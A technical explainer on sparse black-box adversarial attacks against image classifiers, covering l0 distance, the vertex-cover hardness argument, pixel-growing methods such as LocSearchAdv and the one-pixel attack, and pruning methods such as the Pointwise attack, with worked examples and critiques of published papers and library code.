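# Sparse black-box attacks that grow or prune the set of changed pixels, and why they are slow or get stuck

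## What is a sparse black-box attack, and why is the smallest set of pixels hard to find?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "ostrich" or "stop sign", to a picture based on its pixel values. An adversarial example is an altered picture that the classifier mislabels even though it labelled the original correctly. Methods for making adversarial examples are called attacks, and most of them change nearly every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack instead changes as few pixels as possible but can change each one by any amount, so the altered pixels are often noticeable, though a person can still recognize what the picture shows. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compare the setting to a camera with failed pixels or to dirt on a windshield.

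In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's parameters and use them to compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, and instead sends an image to the classifier, reads the output and decides what to send next. Each image sent is one query. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) points out that queries can cost money when the classifier is part of a paid service.

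Black-box attacks also differ in how much of the output they see. A score-based attack sees the classifier's score or probability for each class, and a decision-based attack sees only the top label. (Some papers say "hard-label" for decision-based; *RLGPA* (2026), which plans its queries with reinforcement learning, is one.) The difference is large in practice. Write f_j(x′) for the score of class j on the altered image x′, and y for the true class. The margin is

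$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x'),$$

and the label flips when the margin falls below zero. Suppose that changing one pixel lowers the margin from 4.0 to 3.1. A score-based attacker learns that the pixel helps. A decision-based attacker sees the same label as before and learns almost nothing.

The number of pixels an attack changes also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested a sparse attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label would do, 410 when the target was a random class, and 5,200 when the target was the class the network considered least likely.

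### Counting changed pixels

The changed set is the set of pixels at which the altered image differs from the original, and its size is the l0 distance. For a grey image with d pixels,

$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}[x'_i \neq x_i],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A colour pixel has three channels (red, green and blue), and Croce and Hein count it once if any of them changes:

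$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{c\in\{R,G,B\}} \mathbb{1}[x'_{ic} \neq x_{ic}].$$

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), a theoretical paper, instead defines l0 distance as the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. In a grey image each pixel is one coordinate, but a colour image stored as a list of numbers has three per pixel, one for each colour channel, so recolouring a single pixel can add 3 to the distance. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) treats counting pixels and counting channels as separate problems whose results are not directly comparable. A budget of 50 channels is much tighter than a budget of 50 pixels, because it allows a free choice of colour at only 16 pixels. The paper's attack raised the error rate of one ImageNet network to 98.2% with 50 pixels and to 92.8% with 50 channels.

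### Why trying every set fails

With these definitions the attacker's problem is short to state:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x')<0,$$

where every channel of x′ must stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. A common variant fixes a budget of k pixels and asks only whether some wrong label is within reach. Solving that variant for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on solves the original problem, because the first k that works is the size of the smallest changed set. Either way the attacker has two things to choose, which pixels to change and what values to give them, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts it.

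Choosing the new pixel values is easier than choosing which pixels to change. Croce and Hein try only 8 colours per pixel, those in which each channel is either 0 or 1 (black, white, pure red and so on), instead of the roughly 16.8 million available in an ordinary image file. They may therefore miss a pixel that works only at an intermediate colour. The possible sets of pixels are too numerous to search exhaustively. The table gives the number of candidates for a 32 by 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, and the time needed to try them all at an assumed 1,000 queries per second.

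| Pixels changed | Possible sets | Colourings of each set | Images to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 523,776 | 64 | 33.5 million | 9 hours |
| 3 | 178 million | 512 | 91 billion | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 45.5 billion | 4,096 | 187 trillion | 5,900 years |

This picture is tiny. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, changing just two pixels gives about 81 billion possible images.

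### What is known about NP-hardness

The table rules out exhaustive search, but a cleverer method might still find the smallest set quickly. A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. For example, a computer can sort a list of 1,000 numbers almost instantly, even though the list has far more than 91 billion possible orderings.

The usual explanation is that the problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve it in time polynomial in the size of the input, every problem in the class NP could also be solved in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. Papers on sparse attacks tend to give little support for this claim. *SegPAR* (2026), an attack on networks that label every part of a scene, simply states that identifying the influential pixels is NP-hard. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) says the same of l0 minimisation,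 but the works it cites are about sparse approximation, least squares and convex optimisation, not fooling neural networks. Balkanski and colleagues call their black-and-white version computationally hard because there are at least "d choose k" candidates, but a large number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard, since a list can be sorted quickly despite its many possible orderings.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that does fit. It covers models with binary inputs and two labels. The problem is to decide, given a model, an input and a number k, whether flipping at most k of the input's bits can change the label. This is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, even when the networks have only a few layers.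 The problem is easy for a linear classifier, because each flip changes the score by the same amount whatever the other flips are. It is enough to try the k bits whose flips push the score furthest towards the other label, leaving out any that push it the wrong way. If flipping these doesn't change the label, no other choice of k bits can.

The difficulty therefore comes from pixels that interact. Barceló and colleagues prove it using vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing at most k points of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. A small network with one pixel per point of the graph, all initially black (value 0), shows the connection. For each edge between points u and v, one ReLU unit computes max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), which is 1 while both pixels are black and 0 once either is white. The output unit adds these values and switches the label only if the total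 is zero. Turning k pixels white therefore flips the label exactly when the corresponding k points form a vertex cover. Allowing shades of grey doesn't reduce the number of pixels needed, since the total can reach zero only if every edge has an endpoint that is no longer black.

Finding the smallest set of pixels is at least as hard with black-box access as with the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can answer the attack's queries themselves. A black-box attack that always found the smallest set in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve vertex cover in polynomial time.

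This result concerns the worst network that someone could build, and the problem may be much easier for trained classifiers. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus among the limitations of their analysis. The result also assumes that k may grow with the image. If k stays at three, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, growing with the cube of the number of pixels, but 91 billion queries is still too many to be practical.

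How hard it is to find the smallest set is a separate question from how large that set is. Balkanski and colleagues also present "hardness results", but these show that some classifiers are robust. For example, they prove that there is a two-class linear classifier for which a random black-and-white image of d pixels needs at least √d/8 pixel flips on average to change its class, or 4 flips for a 32 by 32 image. Although this classifier resists small changes, ranking the pixels by importance finds the smallest set straight away.

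### Growing and pruning

Practical attacks adjust the set of changed pixels step by step, without guaranteeing that the final set is the smallest. A growing attack starts with one or a few changed pixels and adds more until the label flips. A pruning attack starts from an adversarial example, usually one with far too many changed pixels, and restores pixels to their original values while keeping the label wrong. Carlini and Wagner contrasted their own white-box attack, which shrinks the set of pixels it may change, with an earlier white-box attack that grows this set.

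The earlier one is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. In each round, it computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every input value and uses these derivatives to score each input. An input scores zero if raising it would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the gain for the target class multiplied by the loss for the rest. JSMA changes the top-scoring input by a preset amount, recomputes the derivatives and scores, and stops when the target label appears or the changes reach a limit. The version that Carlini and Wagner tested scores inputs in pairs, which is impractical for large images. A 299 by 299 colour image needs about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations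 per round. They recorded JSMA as failing on ImageNet altogether.

Their own l0 attack begins with every pixel open to change. It uses a second attack, which minimises Euclidean distance, to find an adversarial example that changes only the open pixels. For each pixel it then multiplies the size of the change by the gradient at that point, as an estimate of how much the pixel contributes to the wrong label. It closes the pixel with the smallest product, permanently fixing it at its original value, and runs the Euclidean attack again from where it left off. The loop ends when the Euclidean attack can no longer succeed using the remaining open pixels. Closing the pixel with the smallest change instead, without using the gradient, gave l0 distances 1.5 times as large.

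On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 grey images of handwritten digits, the shrinking attack needed to change 16 pixels on average for a random target class, and the better of two JSMA variants needed 45. The gap can't all be credited to shrinking the set rather than growing it, because the shrinking attack also re-optimises the values of all the pixels it can still change in every round, while JSMA moves each chosen input by a fixed step. Both attacks rely on gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have.

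Three years later, Croce and Hein applied the distinction to black-box attacks, writing that most existing black-box l0 attacks either grow a small set of changed pixels until it fools the classifier or shrink a set that already does. For growing, they cite JSMA and LocSearchAdv, the score-based greedy search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. For pruning, they cite the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Pointwise attack, a decision-based method from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. But JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack are white-box, as Croce and Hein acknowledge in their own table of results, so only LocSearchAdv and the Pointwise attack are black-box examples.

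The division into growing and pruning attacks is still useful, but it doesn't cover every attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes every pixel-based l0 attack as a local search, with one rule for proposing the next candidate and another for deciding whether to move to it. Growing attacks are searches that mainly add changed pixels, and pruning attacks are searches that mainly remove them. A search can also keep the number of changed pixels fixed and swap one for another, as some later attacks do.

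A pruning attack that has tried each remaining pixel and can restore none of them has reached an irreducible set: a changed set from which no single pixel can return to its original value without the wrong label disappearing. Carlini and Wagner call the outcome of their attack "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", which is almost the same idea. (Almost, because their loop stops the first time that closing a pixel defeats the Euclidean attack, and some other pixel might still have been dispensable.)

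An irreducible set can be far from the smallest. Suppose the graph in the vertex-cover network has one hub connected to 20 outer points, which have no other connections. Turning the 20 outer pixels white flips the label, and restoring any one of them leaves its edge uncovered and brings the old label back. This set of 20 pixels is therefore irreducible, even though turning only the hub's pixel white would also flip the label.

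Irreducibility is also a weak property because it only covers restoring one pixel at a time, with the other changed pixels kept at their current colours. The attack may still work when two neighbouring pixels are restored together, even if restoring either one alone would make it fail, for instance because restoring just one creates an edge that raises the network's score for the true class. Giving one pixel a new colour may also make changing another unnecessary. However, an attacker can check irreducibility with only 20 queries for a changed set of 20 pixels, one for each restored pixel. To check by brute force that the same set is the smallest, the attacker would have to rule out every set of 19 pixels or fewer, in every colouring.

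## How does an attack grow the changed set from a single pixel?

An attacker can check whether changing a single pixel is enough before adding more pixels one at a time. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan began with this check, and they call a pixel critical if some change to that pixel alone makes the network mislabel the image.

### Testing random pixels

Their test picks a pixel at random, overwrites it and reads the label. It needs no scores, so a decision-based attacker can run it too. The images are normalised, meaning that valid channel values run from a negative lower bound to a positive upper bound. For a chosen strength p, the test replaces the value I(b, x, y) of channel b at location (x, y) with

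$$p \cdot \operatorname{sign}(I(b,x,y)).$$

The attack sets channels above zero to p and channels below zero to −p. It therefore tries only one new colour for each pixel, and misses any pixel that would flip the label only if, for example, a bright channel turned dark.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran the test on 1,000 images from each of four datasets of small images, with p set to 1, 5, 10 or 100. Each image got half as many trials as it had pixels. For the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, an average of almost 80% of the sampled pixels were critical at p = 100.

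That figure depends on pixel values that no real picture can contain. If the valid range is −0.5 to 0.5, a channel at 100 is about 100 times as bright as white, measured from black. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds up the products, so one such pixel can outweigh everything around it. The 80% therefore reflects how the network reacts to impossible inputs and gives little idea of how many pixels are critical within the valid range. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge this problem and give it as the reason for their second attack.

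Random testing doesn't need critical pixels to be common, though. If c of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are critical, 512 random picks find at least one of them with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{1024}\right)^{512},$$

which is 39% for a single critical pixel and 99% for ten.

Software libraries have since adopted versions of the test that keep pixel values within the valid range. Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py*, part of an open-source collection of attacks, tries up to 100 random pixels by default and turns each one black and then white. *Score-based attacks*, a manual page for the similar library Foolbox, describes the same idea with a default limit of 1,000 pixels.

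The original test found fewer critical pixels on MNIST and on STL10, a set of 96 by 96 colour photographs. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that most MNIST pixels belong to the blank background, and that one pixel matters less in a larger picture. For ImageNet they therefore changed 50 random pixels at once, about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, and allowed 5,000 random sets per image. A larger p made it easier to find a set that flipped the label, as it had with single pixels. But there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50 pixels, and the test doesn't use the results of failed sets to choose later ones. When a set does work, the test also doesn't identify which of the 50 pixels mattered.

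### How LocSearchAdv adds pixels

LocSearchAdv, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's greedy search, avoids blind guessing by also using the probability that the network assigns to the true class. It tries to lower this probability until another class has a higher one. With their settings, a run goes as follows.

1. Pick 10% of the pixel locations at random. That is 102 locations in a CIFAR-10 image and about 5,000 in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.
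2. For each location, copy the current image, set that one pixel to the probe value (p or −p in each channel, as in the random test), and query the network for the true-class probability.
3. Rank the locations from the lowest probability to the highest and keep the first t = 5.
4. Go back to the current image and change these five pixels together. Multiply each channel by r = 1.5, and wrap any value that leaves the valid range round to the other end.
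5. Query the new image. If its top label is wrong, stop.
6. Otherwise, collect every location within d = 5 rows and columns of the five pixels, leave out any pixel that has changed in the last 30 rounds, and return to step 2.

The attack gives up after 150 rounds, by which point it can have changed at most 750 pixels.

The ranking in step 3 follows the paper's explanation, in which the most useful pixels are those that reduce the true-class probability the most. The printed pseudocode reverses this by sorting the probabilities in descending order and taking the first five, which belong to the least useful pixels. The conference version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017), repeats the error. It also adds a targeted attack, which should favour pixels that raise the target's probability but sorts in increasing order. Both orders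 would be right if "score" meant the drop in probability instead of the probability itself, which may be how the mistake arose. The Royal Bank of Canada code correctly sorts the true-class probabilities in ascending order.

The attack tests a different value from the one it finally writes. A probe may lie outside the valid range because the attack discards the copy afterwards, but the changes in step 4 must leave a valid image. The attack also adjusts p as it runs, based on the average true-class probability over the previous round's chosen probes. It raises p if this average is close to 1, which means the probes are hardly affecting the network, and lowers p if the average is low, for example below 0.3. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe this adjustment as helpful but not critical.

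Wrapping can make the written change much larger than a factor of 1.5 suggests. Suppose again that valid values run from −0.5 to 0.5. A channel at 0.2 moves to 0.3. A channel at 0.4 would move to 0.6, which is out of range, so the attack subtracts the width of the range and writes −0.4, turning a bright channel dark. The conference paper argues that wrapping keeps values closer "in absolute sense" to the originals than rounding would. This can only refer to size without the sign, since rounding 0.6 down to the limit of 0.5 would have left the channel much closer to 0.4.

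The 30-round exclusion stops the attack from repeatedly returning to the most sensitive pixels. It also means that no pixel can be chosen twice in the first 31 rounds, so the changed set normally grows by exactly five pixels per round. A pixel whose channels are all exactly zero is an exception, because multiplying by 1.5 doesn't change it. The published algorithm checks the label only after making all five changes, so it normally reports at least five pixels even for an image with a critical pixel.

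The search area covers a smaller share of a larger image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe the neighbourhood as a square with sides of length 2d, or 10, but their formula includes both ends, so the square is 11 by 11, or 121 pixels. Five such squares contain at most 605 pixels, which is more than half of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1.2% of a 224 by 224 one. On a large photograph, the first random sample largely determines where the attack searches, because the search area can move outwards by only five rows or columns per round.

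Library versions of the attack differ, so it helps to know which one is running. By default, the Royal Bank of Canada code starts every round from the original picture, so changes don't accumulate and the set never grows beyond five pixels. Changes accumulate only in a second mode, which imitates Foolbox. Neither mode has a 30-round exclusion, and the default limit is 10 rounds.

### One round with invented numbers

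This example uses an 8 by 8 grey image of the digit 3, with valid pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.80. To keep the example small, the attack changes t = 2 pixels per round and searches within d = 1 row and column, with p = 1 and r = 1.5. The first round probes six pixels, about ten percent of the 64.

| Location (row, column) | Current value | Probe value | True-class probability with the probe |
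|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.52 |
| (4, 4) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| (6, 6) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.74 |
| (7, 2) | −0.25 | −1 | 0.77 |
| (2, 7) | −0.10 | −1 | 0.79 |
| (5, 1) | −0.45 | −1 | 0.83 |

The attack selects (2, 3) and (4, 4). The printed pseudocode would have selected (5, 1) and (2, 7), although the probe at (5, 1) raises the network's confidence that the digit is a 3.

The pixel at (2, 3) goes from 0.30 to 0.45. The pixel at (4, 4) goes from 0.40 to 0.60, which wraps round to −0.40. Suppose the true-class probability of the new image is 0.66. This is a smaller drop than the probe at (2, 3) caused on its own, which can happen because the attack set that pixel to 0.45 instead of 1 and had never tested the two changes together.

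The label is still 3, so a second round begins. The 3 by 3 squares around the two changed pixels share two locations, so together they cover 16. Leaving out the two changed pixels gives 14 new probes. Suppose that after the attack changes the best two, the network gives 0.41 to the digit 3 and 0.47 to the digit 8. The label is now 8, so the attack stops with a changed set of four pixels, without checking whether all four were necessary.

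### How often LocSearchAdv succeeds

The published tables list the network's error rate before and after the attack. The second figure includes images that the network had already misclassified, so it overstates what the attack achieved. The success rate on correctly classified images is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{100 - E_{\text{before}}},$$

with both error rates in percent. Croce and Hein report success rates that match this formula, 91.39% on MNIST and 97.32% on CIFAR-10. They took the results from the original paper because neither its code nor its models were available.

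The next table shows the formula applied to the other results. Network in Network and VGG are convolutional networks. The versions used for the three smaller datasets include batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training.

| Dataset | Network | Error before | Error after | Success rate | Pixels changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network in Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91.4% | 2.24% (18 pixels) |
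| MNIST | VGG | 0.44% | 93.48% | 93.5% | 2.20% (17) |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97.3% | 3.75% (38) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 11.62% | 97.51% | 97.2% | 3.16% (32) |
| STL10 | Network in Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 40.4% | 1.20% (111) |
| STL10 | VGG | 26.50% | 65.76% | 53.4% | 1.11% (102) |
| ImageNet | VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 84.6% | 0.43% (216) |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 0.55% (276) |

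The correction matters most where the network was already making many mistakes. On VGG-19, the attack flipped fewer than half of the images that the network had classified correctly, even though the error rate was 72%.

The attack changes more pixels on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although the percentages in the last column make it look sparser there. The average number of changed pixels rises from 38 to 216, while their share of the image falls from 3.75% to 0.43%. These averages cover only successful attacks. Image size doesn't explain the low success rates on STL10, since the attack succeeded much more often against VGG CNN-S on ImageNet images, which have over five times as many pixels.

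Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that LocSearchAdv is more effective than the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that shifts every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of the gradient. Their tables support this for the networks with batch normalisation. But on STL10 without batch normalisation, the gradient method flipped about 80% of the correctly classified images for Network in Network and 72% for VGG-19, compared with 27% and 48% for LocSearchAdv.

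On CIFAR-10, when the attack had to push the true class out of one network's top four guesses, its success rate fell from 97% to 59%, and the average number of changed pixels rose from 33 to 74. In the targeted version, the success rate ranged from 21% when the target was "frog" to 72% when it was "bird".

### Does the search find the pixels that matter most?

A white-box attacker can rank pixels with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by the absolute derivative of the true-class probability with respect to the pixel's value, taking the largest score across the three colour channels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared this ranking with the pixels LocSearchAdv chose on ImageNet. On average, just over 23% of the pixels the attack changed were in the top 10% of the saliency map, compared with about 10% expected from random choices.

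They find the difference highly significant, but their test assumes that the attack picked 200 pixels independently. After the first round, the attack searches only near pixels it has already changed, so if one of its first five pixels falls in a salient region, many later ones probably will too. The evidence is therefore weaker than the test suggests, though the overlap is still more than twice what chance would give.

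More than three quarters of the changed pixels lie outside the most salient tenth. Even a good search would likely produce some mismatch, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to the original image, while LocSearchAdv makes large changes to an image it has already altered. LocSearchAdv also leaves 90% of the pixels out of its first sample.

### The one-pixel attack searches without growing

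In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) fixed the number of pixels in advance at one, three or five and searched for the best way to change that many. Their attack is also score-based, but it doesn't grow the changed set. A three-pixel run starts from scratch instead of adding two pixels to a one-pixel result, and any of its pixels can move to a new location at any time.

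The search method is differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. A candidate for one pixel is a list of five numbers: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. A candidate for five pixels has 25 numbers. The attack begins with 400 random candidates and makes a new one, or child, for each of them according to

$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

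where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three different candidates chosen at random. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, although Su and colleagues describe the formula as the usual one, which subtracts.) Suppose that the three are (10, 12, 200, 30, 90), (20, 8, 120, 60, 40) and (14, 16, 100, 40, 80). The child is (13, 8, 210, 40, 70), which means painting the pixel at column 13, row 8 with the colour (210, 40, 70).

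The attack compares each child only with the parent at the same position in the population and keeps the better of the two. For a targeted attack, "better" means a higher probability for the target class. Because the attack doesn't compare all candidates with one another, a mediocre one in a different part of the image can stay in the population and later help to produce a good one. The attack runs for at most 100 generations, stopping early once the target's probability passes 50% or, in the untargeted attack on ImageNet, once the true class's probability falls below 5%.

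Su and colleagues tested three networks on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and then on the original test set. They also report untargeted success rates for a random search, which sets random pixels to random colours.

| Network | One-pixel attack, Kaggle images | Random search, Kaggle images | One-pixel attack, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
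| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The original test set gives a better estimate than the more striking Kaggle results, because many of the Kaggle images contain added noise or other alterations, and that experiment included images the networks had already misclassified. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and one pixel was enough for roughly a quarter to a third of them. For such images, LocSearchAdv would normally return a set at least five times larger than necessary, because it adds five pixels at a time.

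The advantage over random search is also hard to measure exactly. Su and colleagues say that the random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. It is not clear how the two statements fit together.

Allowing more pixels helped up to a point. On the Kaggle images, the untargeted success rate was 86.53% with three pixels and 86.34% with five. An attack allowed five pixels can make any change that an attack allowed three can, so a perfect search would do at least as well with five on the same network and images. Either the evolutionary search was less effective with more choices, or the two figures come from different networks. According to the paper's text, both experiments used the all-convolutional network, but a table caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel one.

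Changing one pixel fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16.04% of 150 ImageNet images. The average probability of the wrong label was only 23%, perhaps because the search selected changes that reduced the true class's probability, without targeting a particular wrong label.

For small images, the evolutionary search can take more queries than trying every pixel. On CIFAR-10, it averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 queries per run, depending on the network. The exhaustive one-pixel test described earlier, which tries only the eight extreme colours, takes 8,192. Those queries cover every possible wrong label at once, whereas Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine targets. On ImageNet, where the images were 227 by 227 pixels, the evolutionary search averaged 25,600 queries, about 6% of the 412,232 that the exhaustive test would need.

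Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies published since 2017 and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method for one-pixel attacks. They also criticise the field's heavy use of small test datasets, where exhaustive testing is most feasible.

Differential evolution can miss many changes that would work. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a white-box method that runs the network on an image, then uses a constraint solver to look for inputs that would send the computation down a different path. The tests used three small transformers and two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each method had 900 seconds per case and could change only one input coordinate, which is less than a whole pixel. Over 500 pairs of a network and an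 image, the solver flipped the label in 60% and differential evolution in 15%. So in at least 225 cases, a single-coordinate change existed that differential evolution failed to find in the time allowed.

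## How does an attack prune an adversarial example to fewer pixels?

LocSearchAdv and the one-pixel attack both use class probabilities to decide which of two candidate images is better. An attacker who sees only the top label can't rank two images that get the same label. Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise attack for this situation. It first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels white or black, until the classifier gives a wrong label. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, setting each back to its original value and querying the classifier. It keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong and undoes any that brings back the true label. It repeats this with the remaining changed pixels until it can't restore any of them.

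### Why seeing only labels favours pruning

Suppose an attacker must change at least four pixels to make a model misclassify a handwritten digit. The model still returns the true label for every image with one, two or three changed pixels. An attacker who adds pixels one by one therefore gets the same result from each query through the third pixel, and can't tell a useful pixel from a useless one. A 28 by 28 image has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, and the failed queries don't help the attacker choose which set to try next.

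An attacker who starts from an adversarial example can restore one changed pixel and check the model's label. If the label doesn't change, the set of changed pixels is now one pixel smaller. If the true label returns, that pixel is necessary for as long as the other changed pixels stay as they are.

Labels still don't show how much each pixel contributes. When the noise has pushed the image far into the wrong class, the attacker can restore almost any single pixel and the image will still be misclassified, even if that pixel would be needed in a smaller set of changes. The order in which the attacker tests pixels therefore affects which ones stay changed.

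The noise stage also grows the set of changed pixels, but it picks them at random. This works because many different sets of pixels can usually flip the label, so the noise only has to contain enough helpful changes. On the ordinary network that Schott and colleagues tested, the noise typically changed 44 pixels and the finished attack changed nine. If fooling the network required changing nine particular pixels, a random set of 44 would include all nine about twice in a trillion tries.

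Random noise is much less likely to produce one chosen wrong label than just any wrong label, so a targeted attack needs a different start. An older version of Foolbox lets the user supply an adversarial image to begin from, according to its manual page *Decision-based attacks*. This can be an ordinary picture of the target class, since the classifier already gives it the target label. But two photographs differ at nearly every pixel, so the attack has far more pixels to prune.

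### Why the attack ends with an irreducible set

An example with invented numbers shows why the attack has to go through the pixels more than once. The clean image has a margin of 2.0, and the noise has changed four pixels. For simplicity, each change shifts the margin by a fixed amount: −1.5 for pixel A, −1.0 for B, +0.6 for C and −0.8 for D. The change at C hinders the attack, as some random changes will. The margin is now −0.7, so the label is wrong. The attacker sees the labels but not the margins.

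| Pass | Pixel tested | Margin if restored | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.1 | true | stays changed |
| 1 | A | 0.8 | true | stays changed |
| 1 | B | 0.3 | true | stays changed |
| 1 | C | −1.3 | wrong | restored |
| 2 | D | −0.5 | wrong | restored |
| 2 | A | 1.0 | true | stays changed |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | true | stays changed |
| 3 | A | 1.0 | true | stays changed |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | true | stays changed |

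The attack needed pixel D in the first pass only because changing C had moved the image back towards the true class. Once the attack removed C from the set of changed pixels, it could remove D too. An attack that stopped after one pass would have returned three changed pixels instead of two.

The third pass restores nothing, so every test in it applies to the image that the attack returns. Since none of those tests succeeded, the remaining set of changed pixels is irreducible.

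A single pass is enough for some classifiers. In the vertex-cover network described earlier, turning more pixels white never brings back the old label. A pixel that has to stay changed therefore still has to stay changed after other pixels are restored, so a second pass would find nothing to restore. Image classifiers generally don't have this property, because a changed pixel can help or hurt the attack depending on its colour and surroundings.

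The guarantee also assumes that the same image always gets the same label. If the classifier has a random component, a chance misclassification can lead the attacker to restore a pixel whose change was needed, and the final image may then fail to fool the classifier when it is tested again.

### How the software differs from the description

Schott and colleagues published the attack as part of Foolbox and ran their experiments with version 1.3. Foolbox's release notes for version 3.3.2 (2022) list the attack as a new feature. The manuals for both major versions describe a procedure that differs from the paper's in two ways.

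One difference is that the software can restore a pixel's red value without restoring its green and blue values. According to Foolbox, the attack works on "each dimension of the input individually", and a colour pixel has three dimensions, one per channel. If the noise turned a black pixel white, restoring only the red value would make it cyan, and it would still count as one changed pixel. By default, the current version adds the same noise to all three channels of a pixel, even though it removes the noise from each channel separately.

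As a result, the final set may not be irreducible when counted in pixels. The attack has checked that no single channel can return to its original value, but restoring all three channels of a pixel together might still leave the label wrong. For example, the network might classify the image correctly when restoring one channel turns the pixel cyan, but still misclassify it when restoring all three turns the pixel black. One more pass that restores whole pixels would find such cases. This problem doesn't arise on MNIST, where each pixel has only one value.

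The software also runs a binary search that the paper's description doesn't mention. When restoring a value completely would make the label correct again, the software looks for the value closest to the original that keeps the label wrong. Suppose a pixel was 0 in the original, the noise set it to 1, and the label is wrong whenever the pixel is above 0.37. The search tries 0.5, which keeps the label wrong, then 0.25, which doesn't, then 0.375, which does, and so on until it is close to 0.37.

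This makes the change less visible, but the pixel still differs from the original, so the search itself doesn't reduce the l0 distance. It is meant to reduce Euclidean distance, and users of the current version can switch it off through the "l2_binary_search" option. Schott and colleagues also measured Pointwise by Euclidean distance, and it did poorly. Its median distance on the ordinary network was 3.4, compared with 1.2 for the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack designed to minimise that distance.

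Neither the paper nor the manuals specify the order in which the attack visits pixels. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019), from Huawei's separate security library, uses a random order. It treats the image as a single list of values, so it too prunes colour images channel by channel. After each successful restoration, it shuffles the list and starts again. The paper's description suggests that the attack instead moves on to the next pixel, which avoids repeating tests that have just failed.

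MindSpore's version doesn't always reach an irreducible set, even when each channel value is counted separately. Its restoration stage runs for at most 1,000 rounds by default and restores at most one value per round. That is enough for MNIST, where an image has 784 values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, so noise that changes 2% of them leaves about 3,000 to test. A second stage then runs for up to 1,000 rounds, each of which either restores one value or uses a ten-step binary search to move it closer to its original value.

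That second stage also appears to have a bug. When a restoration fails, the code doesn't put the changed value back in the copy it uses for testing. Later tests therefore restore several values at once, and a test may succeed on a different image from the one the code returns. The function then reports success without checking the final label. Sending the returned image to the classifier once more would show whether the attack actually succeeded.

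### What pruning gained on MNIST

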